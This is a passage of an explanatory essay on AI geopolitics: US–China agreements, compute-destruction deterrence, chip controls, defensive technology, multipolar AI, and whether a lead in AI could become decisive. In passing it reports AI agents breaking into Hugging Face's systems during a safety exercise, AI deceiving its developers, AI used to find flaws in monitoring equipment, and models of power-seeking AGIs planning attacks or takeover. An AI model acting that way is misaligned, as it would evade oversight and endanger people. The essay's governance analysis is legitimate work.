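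Davidson acknowledges that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a lack of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A might create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the agreement holds and 80% if it breaks down. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without an agreement at 50% should prefer the agreement as long as its chance of breaking down is below 60%, which is almost 9% a year over ten years. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe without an agreement at 10% should accept it only if its chance of breaking down is below 7%, or about 0.7% a year.

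Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions. According to 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He prefers Plan A because he considers the alternatives worse.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson raised the dry tinder problem when he commented on a draft, and the AI Futures Project's answer is to make the growth in computing power reversible. If the agreement failed, both countries would lose the data centres they had built under it, which Davidson calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country.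 Each government could then destroy the other's new computing power without killing people or attacking the other's territory.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that the owners agree beforehand to make their data centres vulnerable, which removes much of the doubt about whether an attack would work or start a wider war.

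Davidson describes several ways the threat could fail. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, especially if the cheating government had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring equipment. During that time it could smuggle out its new algorithms and models, disable the shutdown mechanism, or fly in troops to protect its data centres. It could also prepare to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival discovered the violation. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment, and banning each country's forces from the region around its own data centres.

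If Europe caught up and became a third AI power, it might put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European project on its own and would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could also start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not prevent it.

Davidson worries most that a government able to carry out the threat would choose not to. If China destroyed American data centres after an American violation, it would expect to lose its own. The fear of retaliation that keeps the peace in a nuclear standoff would discourage China from enforcing the agreement under Plan A.

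The losses would also extend well beyond data centres. A country that kept its chip factories could soon replace its lost data centres, and one with billions of robots could soon replace the factories. Enforcement would therefore mean destroying most of the new economy on both sides. If China thought this destruction would take away 40% of everything it cared about, and a catastrophe would take away all of it, it should carry out the threat only if doing so cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 40 percentage points. A government that had become less worried about AI since signing the agreement would probably hesitate.

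China would have another reason to hesitate before breaking the agreement. Each country could keep its pre-agreement chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, and the United States began with about ten times as many as China. Under Plan A, the American advantage would shrink to less than two to one by 2040. If the two countries destroyed each other's chips outside storage, the ten-to-one ratio would return, leaving China in a much weaker position. For the same reason, an American government that cared mainly about its lead might have less to fear from a breakdown than the plan assumes.

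Davidson suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could wipe out most of the world's new wealth. It would also require both governments to trust AI with weapons years before AI is expected to be proved aligned under Plan A.

### Limiting chips or halting altogether

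Davidson would prefer to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Less computing power would build up, so a breakdown of the agreement would be less sudden. Governments could also change course more easily. They could add chips later if software proved more dangerous than expected, whereas nobody would want to tear down data centres that had become extremely valuable.

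His approach has drawbacks. Software leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware does, although better security would help, as would algorithms that work only on large systems. Smaller models might also have to reason in patterns of numbers that people cannot read, while larger ones could keep writing out their thoughts in words. Davidson is unsure which route is safer overall. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that limiting chips would be easier to enforce. A contributor to the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks tight limits on chips could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

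MIRI proposes a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China, to stop all progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. It would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban dangerous research, while letting people go on using today's AI. Its supporters accept that the world would give up many benefits, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the powers it requires could help authoritarian governments. But they argue that racing to superintelligence would be even riskier.

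A halt avoids the dry tinder problem but makes small violations matter more. In a world with enormous legal data centres, a covert project with 100,000 chips would probably fall behind. If other countries had dismantled their chip factories, the same project might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The parties to MIRI's agreement would therefore need to find a larger share of the world's chips than the parties to Plan A would, and keep finding them for longer.

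Supporters of a halt also disagree with the AI Futures Project about what people would do with the extra time. One reader of the announcement wants several decades to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetic changes, so that wiser generations could decide about superintelligence. Kokotajlo's group replied that it would take at least two generations for most people to go from abhorring such methods to using them, and that improving the whole population would be unlikely even within 60 years. Enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster. The group still lists a long halt, called Plan S, among its alternative scenarios and says it might be better than Plan A.

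Both approaches require inspectors to enter data centres, but engineers could also build some of the rules into the chips. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a 2025 design that adds a separate processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules and can stop the chip if it doesn't. The parties can update the rules later. China could then verify that a model being trained in an American data centre was not forbidden, without seeing the model itself.

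*5 Plan A scenarios* describes this approach as attractive because it needs less intrusive monitoring and lets private companies build and run the data centres. But the necessary chips do not exist yet, and millions of older ones would still need separate controls. A protected chip's owner could also spend years trying to disable its safeguards, and a distant government would find this much harder to notice than a new data centre. The essay also discusses replacing two rival sets of data centres with a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

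In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander disputes many readers' objection that tracking chips would lead to a global surveillance state. He compares it to the common Silicon Valley habit of claiming that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. He has a good case while dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips, since hardly anyone owns that many. The case would weaken if a few machines were enough, and Alexander gives this as a reason the agreement should not last many decades.

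### The bargain over power

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Combined with Kokotajlo's 15% risk, this implies only a 4% to 17% chance that they adopt it and avoid catastrophe.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better inspections cannot settle who should be more powerful. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms might persuade Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If an agreement preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as a way of using technology to contain it.

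Davidson shares part of this concern. He fears that if the agreement collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it does today. Its industrial strength might then give it a decisive strategic advantage, which he thinks would probably put a single dictator in charge of the world. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship, but he would like a version that keeps the present balance between the two countries.

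Plan A's defenders can answer that a government would accept a smaller lead if it feared superintelligence enough. The scenario assumes that a series of crises creates this fear in Washington. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American advances. As one of the first steps, he favours limiting research to perhaps 20% of companies' computing power and reserving the rest for serving customers. This limit would reduce the risk of an intelligence explosion without requiring either country to trust the other.

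### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China took a much smaller step in late September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, they announced a series of talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

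The incident channel might handle events like the one in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for a warning. But both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be near the most that current relations allow.

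In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the talks that he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such exchanges could help each side understand the other's safety work, but they would not let either one check what the other was training.

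Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

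Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China win the race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work, either.

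The wider APEC summit added little. China had hoped to make AI regulation a main theme, but in their joint text the leaders only praised the forum's efforts to advance discussion of it, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026).

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition between the two countries, and American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Both support Friedman's view of the bargaining problem, since Plan A would require the United States to help China catch up. They also make Kokotajlo's proposal to start with domestic rules the easier route, because the American government could limit its own companies'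 research without first settling how much power China should have.

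## The case for defensive technology and widely shared AI

Deterrence and treaties both rely on governments to restrain one another. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather build technology that protects people even when governments fail. He proposed this in an essay in late 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised and democratic defensive acceleration. He wants technology to keep advancing quickly, with inventors favouring tools that make protection easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority.

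Buterin thinks safety and freedom go together because people who can easily defend themselves are better able to govern themselves. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia whose peoples long lived beyond the reach of lowland states. On the open Eurasian steppe, which was hard to defend, people had to conquer or be conquered. If attack becomes easy everywhere, he expects a period of general war, followed by the rule of whoever is strongest.

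### Four kinds of defence

Buterin first separates physical attacks from digital ones. To defend against large physical attacks, he emphasizes resilient infrastructure more than missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so enabling communities to manage without distant suppliers would save many lives.

He wants to defend against disease with cleaner indoor air, early detection, cheap tests and vaccines that local laboratories can make. The goal is to make protection widely available within a month of an outbreak's start. In a story set in 2042, he imagines a dangerous new virus that dies out without compulsory measures. Ventilation slows its spread, and about 60% of people wear masks when pocket sensors detect the virus and stay home if they test positive.

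Such partial measures could be enough when combined, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice, and this prevents 60% of the infections they would have caused, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Either measure alone would have left it above 1. But with both measures in place, a virus twice as contagious would still infect 1.92 people per case, so defences built for natural diseases might fail against an engineered one.

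Buterin divides digital defence into two kinds, depending on whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where they would, such as someone breaking into a bank account. Its tools include software mathematically proved to work as intended, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing their names. People often disagree about what counts as propaganda or a scam, so "info defence" needs tools that people across political divides trust. One example is Community Notes, which publishes corrections on the social network X when users with different views approve of them.

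### Why Buterin distrusts the centre

Buterin argues that a central authority is often a source of danger itself. He points out that governments funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Tyrants have never been able to watch everyone, and they have needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. AI surveillance and robot armies could remove both limits on their power.

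In nine small online polls that Buterin ran in 2023, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that a single AI project would struggle to win public consent.

Yet Buterin doubts that many independent superintelligences would keep one another in check. One program used to run more than 70% of Ethereum's network, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked hard to reduce it. A self-improving AI could pull ahead too quickly for any such effort. He thinks that even if the balance held, people might live as the pets of their machines. He would therefore start with AI tools under close human direction, and eventually connect human brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI.

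He found one criticism of his first essay especially convincing. AI safety researchers told him that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence could be only a few years away. He now suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that is too weak, building an emergency brake into industrial AI chips. The chips would stop unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. Approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. The brake could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

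Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a program that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. The brake would also create a new centre of power, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by withholding its approval.

### Security from many breakable parts

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds emerging technologies, argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single project controlling AGI. She says such a project could impose its values on everyone and then stagnate. The unlimited power it offered would attract ruthless people, and outsiders would have one target to attack or blackmail. An AI might also deceive a single project more easily than it could deceive independent testers around the world. Duettmann thinks a multipolar world deserves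 more study, but she does not claim that it is better or more likely.

Duettmann's model for a secure plural world is seL4, the small core of a computer operating system. It gives each part of the system only the access needed for its job, so an intruder who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the rest. Its designers proved mathematically that this isolation works, and systems built on it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Duettmann wants institutions and AI systems to follow the same principle. But seL4's designers could specify exactly what each part was allowed to do, which nobody can do for a society of competing governments, companies and AI agents.

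Duettmann also hopes that AI will make cooperation easier. Personal AI agents could search for useful deals and negotiate them, and programs that can read one another's code could check whether a partner will honor an agreement. As the gains from cooperation grew, more people would accept deals that made them much better off, even if others gained more.

### Whether many systems are safer than one

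The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, what happens if researchers cannot reliably align AI. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of being safe, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second outcome, although a single winner may be more likely under their own model of attack timing. They think humans could gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do, even if most AI systems are misaligned. A reader of Duettmann's essay similarly argues that people too weak to defeat any superintelligence might still decide a conflict between two.

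The argument assumes that an aligned minority of AI systems can protect people from the misaligned majority. The chance of having enough aligned systems depends heavily on how large that minority must be. The table shows this chance if each system has an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Number of systems | If 5% must be aligned | If 20% must be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
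| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 89% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.2% |

If people are safe when only 5% of systems are aligned, a hundred systems are far safer than one, but if the threshold is 20%, a hundred systems almost guarantee disaster, and a single system, though risky, would be safer. The example doesn't establish which threshold is right. A few aligned systems might be enough to protect people if they only had to expose a plot and warn everyone, but it would take many more if they had to win a war.

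The chances are also unlikely to be independent. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one may appear in most of the others. If all hundred systems had the same flaws, having a hundred would be no safer than having one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AI systems could kill human bystanders. Suppose a hundred systems give people a 98% chance of enough protection but carry a 5% annual risk of a war that destroys humanity. Suppose also that a single system has a 10% chance of being aligned and, if aligned, would keep people safe indefinitely. The chance of survival with a hundred systems would fall below 10% after about 44 years, or about 113 years if the annual risk were 2%.

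### Control against distribution

Some measures that protect people from misuse of AI make it easier for a small group to seize power. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, examines this trade-off in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from terrorists, but it gives those few organisations an advantage over everyone else. Sharing models widely and publishing research reduces that advantage while also helping anyone planning an attack.

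Barak imagines how a restriction could lead to war. Terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the American government panics and withdraws new models from public use. Only AI laboratories and security agencies now have the best systems, and rumours spread about what those systems can do. China stops publishing its models and begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first. Each restriction in this story makes misuse harder but also makes the two powers more afraid of each other.

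He expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run, partly because cheap AI labour would let a small hospital monitor its network around the clock. He therefore considers getting AI tools to defenders at least as important as keeping them from attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he would restrict what models tell users, but only to gain time for better vaccines, early detection and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

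Barak also thinks monitoring can make wide access safer. A North Korean officer loses nothing by making a dangerous request if he expects an American model only to refuse, but he has a good reason not to try if he expects the model's owner to detect the request and expose his plan. AI systems could do the monitoring under strict rules about what they report, so that no human reads ordinary conversations. Users would lose some privacy, but the best models could remain widely available. This works only for models that run on their owner's computers, since someone with a downloaded copy could turn the monitoring off.

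To guard against abuse of power, Barak would give strong AI to legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens. He would not rely on the AI systems themselves to resist a coup, because a system in a secret facility might lack the information to recognise one, and because he does not want AI deciding when to disobey a government.

### Herd and a world of a hundred holders

Herd takes Buterin's fear of centralized power seriously. In *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he writes that an interview with Buterin showed him how much of the opposition to AI regulation comes from this fear, which he had come to consider highly relevant to the risk from AGI. But he does not think dispersing AGI would be safe.

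A reader of Herd's essay suggested in its discussion that a hundred governments, companies and rich individuals might each own an AGI, and that the other 99 would unite against any attacker. Herd thought such a world was too unstable to last more than a few years. He expects explosions to be easier to set off than to stop, so secure software and clean air would not be enough. Defences would also have to stop armed drones and projectiles dropped from orbit. An owner could also attack in secret, or frame a rival and let the others fight.

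Buterin told 80,000 Hours that strong defences in one area can compensate for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but did not clearly give attackers the advantage in war as a whole. A listener objected that good cyber defence does nothing to stop a plague. Buterin's argument applies poorly to attacks that need only one step. It applies best to those that need several, such as when an AI must break into laboratories and deceive their staff before it can release a virus.

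A better answer is that defenders do not have to stop every attack. They only have to make attacking a bad bet, and a large coalition has far more resources than a lone attacker. Suppose a hundred owners have equal resources, and surprise and better weapons make the attacker's resources *m* times as effective as those of the other 99. In a simple model of conflict, the attacker's chance of winning is *m*/(*m* + 99). If defeat would leave it with nothing, attacking pays only when

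*m*/(*m* + 99) > *v*,

where *v* is the value the attacker places on its present position, as a share of the value of ruling everything.

Suppose an owner holds a hundredth of the world's resources. If it considered that position half as good as ruling the world, it would need resources 99 times as effective as everyone else's before attacking was worthwhile. If it considered its position a tenth as good, it would need an advantage of only 11 to 1. If it considered its position only a hundredth as good, it would attack with any advantage. Coalitions therefore protect best against owners who are content with what they have. Duettmann hopes that AI will make cooperation much more rewarding, which would help because owners who become very rich in peacetime have more to lose.

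Barak thinks well-intentioned actors can give defence the advantage in many kinds of conflict if more computing power produces more intelligence and they have most of that computing power and use it wisely. But they must still find out who attacked, agree to respond and survive long enough to do so. The prospect of losing also won't deter people who want destruction for its own sake, like those in Bostrom's vulnerable world, so defences have to stop their attacks.

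Better defences can provoke an attack. Barak warns that a nuclear power might use its weapons before a rival's defences made them useless. If only one country had a shield, it could attack without fear of retaliation, so rivals would need to build such defences together or share them. Air filters and vaccines are safer in this respect, unless a state wants to protect its own people before releasing a disease.

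### Building defences in time, and paying for them

Buterin thinks pessimists underestimate how much defences will improve. In one version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin, quoted in Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout*, objects that the scenario assumes the leading AI improves rapidly while everyone else's abilities hardly change. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 would probably also have wearable devices that print and inject medicines against new infections. He acknowledges that his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise).

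Readers replied that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than humans could describe. One challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that he would struggle to explain how anyone built the defensive tools. The same technical progress enables both attack and defence, but defenders also have to manufacture their tools and persuade billions of people to use them.

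Another reader noted that Buterin's examples of successful protection, such as cleaner air and the recovery of the ozone layer, came after years of visible damage. A civilisation that loses most of its people to a new weapon may never be able to develop a defence.

Even short delays in preparing defences would matter over several decades. Suppose a new method of mass attack appears every ten years, and the annual risk of catastrophe is 5% until defences are ready and 0.1% at other times. If defences are always ready in advance, the chance of lasting 50 years is 95%. It falls to 84% if they are six months late each time, and to 58% if they are two years late. To keep the chance at 90%, defenders would need to have defences ready less than three months after each new method appears. Buterin's goal of a vaccine within a month would meet this standard if people everywhere could get it, but rebuilding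 a city's power grid or replacing vulnerable equipment would take much longer.

Somebody also has to pay for defenses before an attack happens. Suppose a disease detection network costs $10 billion and would save each of a hundred countries $1 billion on average. It would be worth ten times its cost, but no country would gain enough to build it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin leaves open which changes to markets would make such work profitable.

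One of the two partial answers in Buterin's follow-up essay is to make owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a reason to pay for security, but it would not bind armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

The other answer is better funding for tools that benefit everyone. Buterin helped design "quadratic funding", in which a central pot gives more to projects with many small donors than to projects with a few large ones. He admits that it often becomes a popularity contest and neglects obscure but essential software. In his newer scheme, people judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects. Someone still has to provide the money that these methods help divide. Foresight's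 grants for secure AI and neurotechnology come to $3–5 million a year, while the first monitoring equipment for Plan A alone would cost several billion dollars.

The funding would also have to continue through long periods when nothing went wrong. One of Buterin's readers pointed out that his approach depends on supporters who build only suitable technology and reward one another with social approval. To influence what people build in 2200, these supporters would have to pass on their habits as successfully as religions and democracies have passed on theirs.

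## Whether a lead in AI can become decisive before rivals respond

A world of rival powers can last if leads in AI stay small, or if a leader cannot use its lead against a rival that would retaliate. If leads compound, one power will eventually be able to disarm the rest. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times and all decline to use it. If a decisive lead arose only once a decade, and each leader had a 70% chance of holding back, the chance that all five held back over fifty years would be about 17%. A long reflection therefore requires decisive leads to be very rare.

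### When AI research feeds on itself

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out why some people expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate. In their view, once AI began recursive self-improvement, human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress, and hardware might not either, if AI can design better chips. A developer that reached this stage slightly before its rivals would keep extending its lead.

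A fixed delay can turn into a large gap in capability. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, but *L* months later. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
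| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

A huge advantage might be brief. Suppose the leader's capability doubles ten times in three months and then stalls because it has run out of chips. A follower four months behind does the same. The leader would be about a thousand times as capable as the follower for a month, and the gap would close over the following three. To dominate permanently, the leader would have to use its advantage before the gap closed or stop the follower from repeating its progress.

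Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, separates the assumption that AI can speed up AI research from the assumption that the leader can then keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He finds it plausible that both will hold at some point. But the first could be true without the second, and a world of rival powers might then survive a short and very dangerous imbalance.

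### When one economy outgrows the rest

A country could also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing faster than its rivals. In Alexander's example for Plan A, one economy grows by 150% a year and another by 100%, so the ratio of the first to the second rises by 25% a year and is about nine times as large after ten years (1.25^10). If the two economies began equal, the faster-growing one would then produce about 90% of their combined output.

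A leader that began with a quarter of world output would have about 76% after ten years if everyone else grew at 100% a year, and it would need more than 25 years to reach 99%. After ten years, the slower economies would be about a thousand times larger. That might be enough to maintain a nuclear deterrent, since a country can threaten terrible damage without matching its rival's wealth.

Davidson explains why growth rates might differ for so long in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country cannot easily turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and robots it could, and those workers would produce still more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger. Davidson represents this with the equation

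*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one economy is one and a half times as large as another, and begins by growing at 10% a year. The ratio between them reaches 2 after five years, 6 after nine, and 51 shortly before the tenth. The equation then gives infinite output, so physical limits must break the pattern at some point. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

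Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a single unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, and the United States and its allies already have that much. The United States might also reach that share alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

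Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle. A leader has to make its own discoveries, but followers can steal them, take apart its products, or train their own AI on its models' outputs. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad. If a German manufacturer used American AI to redesign its factories, the resulting robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block many profitable sales and cut off friendly democracies. Davidson thinks a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through a group of allies extending today's chip export controls.

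Such a group might worry about the precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the group together, and a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Space could make a temporary economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would keep its advantage even after others copied its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system.

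Davidson finds it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery that doubles itself every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He would bet against machinery doubling that fast immediately after AGI, but in a later note he considered it more likely once AI had improved its own software very rapidly.

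Rivals would see most of this growth, because factories, mines and launch sites are hard to hide. A country whose share of world output was shrinking would have years to copy the leader, trade with it, threaten it or attack it. Economic growth alone is therefore the slowest of these routes to dominance, unless the leader can also protect itself from retaliation.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

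An attacker could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with each. It could combine faint signals from many sensors to find the submarines and trucks that carry missiles. It could break into command systems or send false orders. It could also run factories that make interceptors in vast numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, imagines robot factories producing thousands for every enemy missile.

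The attacker would need these methods to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 warheads that could reach the attacker. The table gives the chance that none arrives, assuming defences have the same independent chance of stopping each warhead that survives the first strike.

| Share of warheads the first strike destroys | Defences stop 90% of the rest | Defences stop 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
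| 90% | 4% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% | 86% |
| 99% | 73% | 97% |

Even if an attacker destroyed 95% of the warheads and stopped 90% of the rest, there would still be a 79% chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory. The true odds could be better or worse, because failures are rarely independent. A successful attack on the command system could stop every launch at once, and a hidden fault in the defences could let every missile through. The victim could also prepare by building decoys, moving its weapons more often, or letting submarine commanders fire if they lose contact with home.

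Specialists are sceptical that a leader could meet this standard. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani on the many demanding technical conditions that would all have to hold. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters of the dominance view can reply that superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has thought of, but a government would then have to risk its cities on inventions it had never used against a nuclear power. It could test a sensor or an interceptor in advance, but it could not rehearse the whole attack.

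A leader might therefore hold back even if an attack would have succeeded, but its rivals might still act because they have to respond to what they fear. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which intelligence officials tell a nuclear power's leaders that a rival will be able to disable their weapons within three months. It predicts worse tensions than at the height of the Cold War, with a high risk of accidents or deliberate war. Those tensions would arise even if the officials were wrong.

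### How long an attack takes to prepare

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the race between attack and defence in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two power-seeking AGIs, one of which starts to develop later than the other. Each needs the same amount of time to become capable of planning an attack or a defence. Let *AT* be the time the leader then needs to prepare its attack, *DT* the time the follower needs to prepare its defence, and *LT* the lag between them. The leader's attack succeeds when

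*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

In this model, the time each AGI takes to become capable does not affect the result, because it delays both equally. A fast rise to superintelligence therefore matters only if it also changes one of the other three times.

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes three, and the follower is four months behind. The defence would be ready after seven months, one month too late. If the follower were only two months behind, its defence would be ready after five months and it would survive. Nobody would know these times exactly. If each follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of two months for attack and defence and one month for the lag, the attack has a 63% chance of being ready before the defence when the lag averages four months. That chance falls to 37% when the lag averages two months and rises to 91% when it averages seven.

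Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks will probably take less time to prepare than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. In computer security, for example, one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker. More investment can reverse this, because a defender with enough resources may be able to fix every flaw.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also allow the leader to choose whether to attack. It attacks if the expected value of doing so, given its chance of success, is higher than the value of leaving its rival alone. If victory is worth 1, peace 0.5 and failure 0, the leader needs a better than 50% chance of success. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to −1, it needs a better than 75% chance. A leader with a 63% chance would therefore attack in the first case but not in the second. They expect attacks in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They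 also find that an AGI unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, since someone else might attack first.

Unlike these AGIs, states already have armies, nuclear weapons and spies, so they can start protecting themselves before they have equally good AI. If the follower began its three months of preparation when the leader began its six, the lag would no longer matter. In the same example, the leader's chance of attacking in time would fall from 63% to 14%. This assumes that ordinary methods can produce an adequate defence. If only superintelligence could design one, the follower would have to wait for it, and the original condition would apply.

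### How far behind the followers are

The best public measure of the lag compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so the comparison also roughly indicates China's progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, a gap of 8 points on its index of general capability. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

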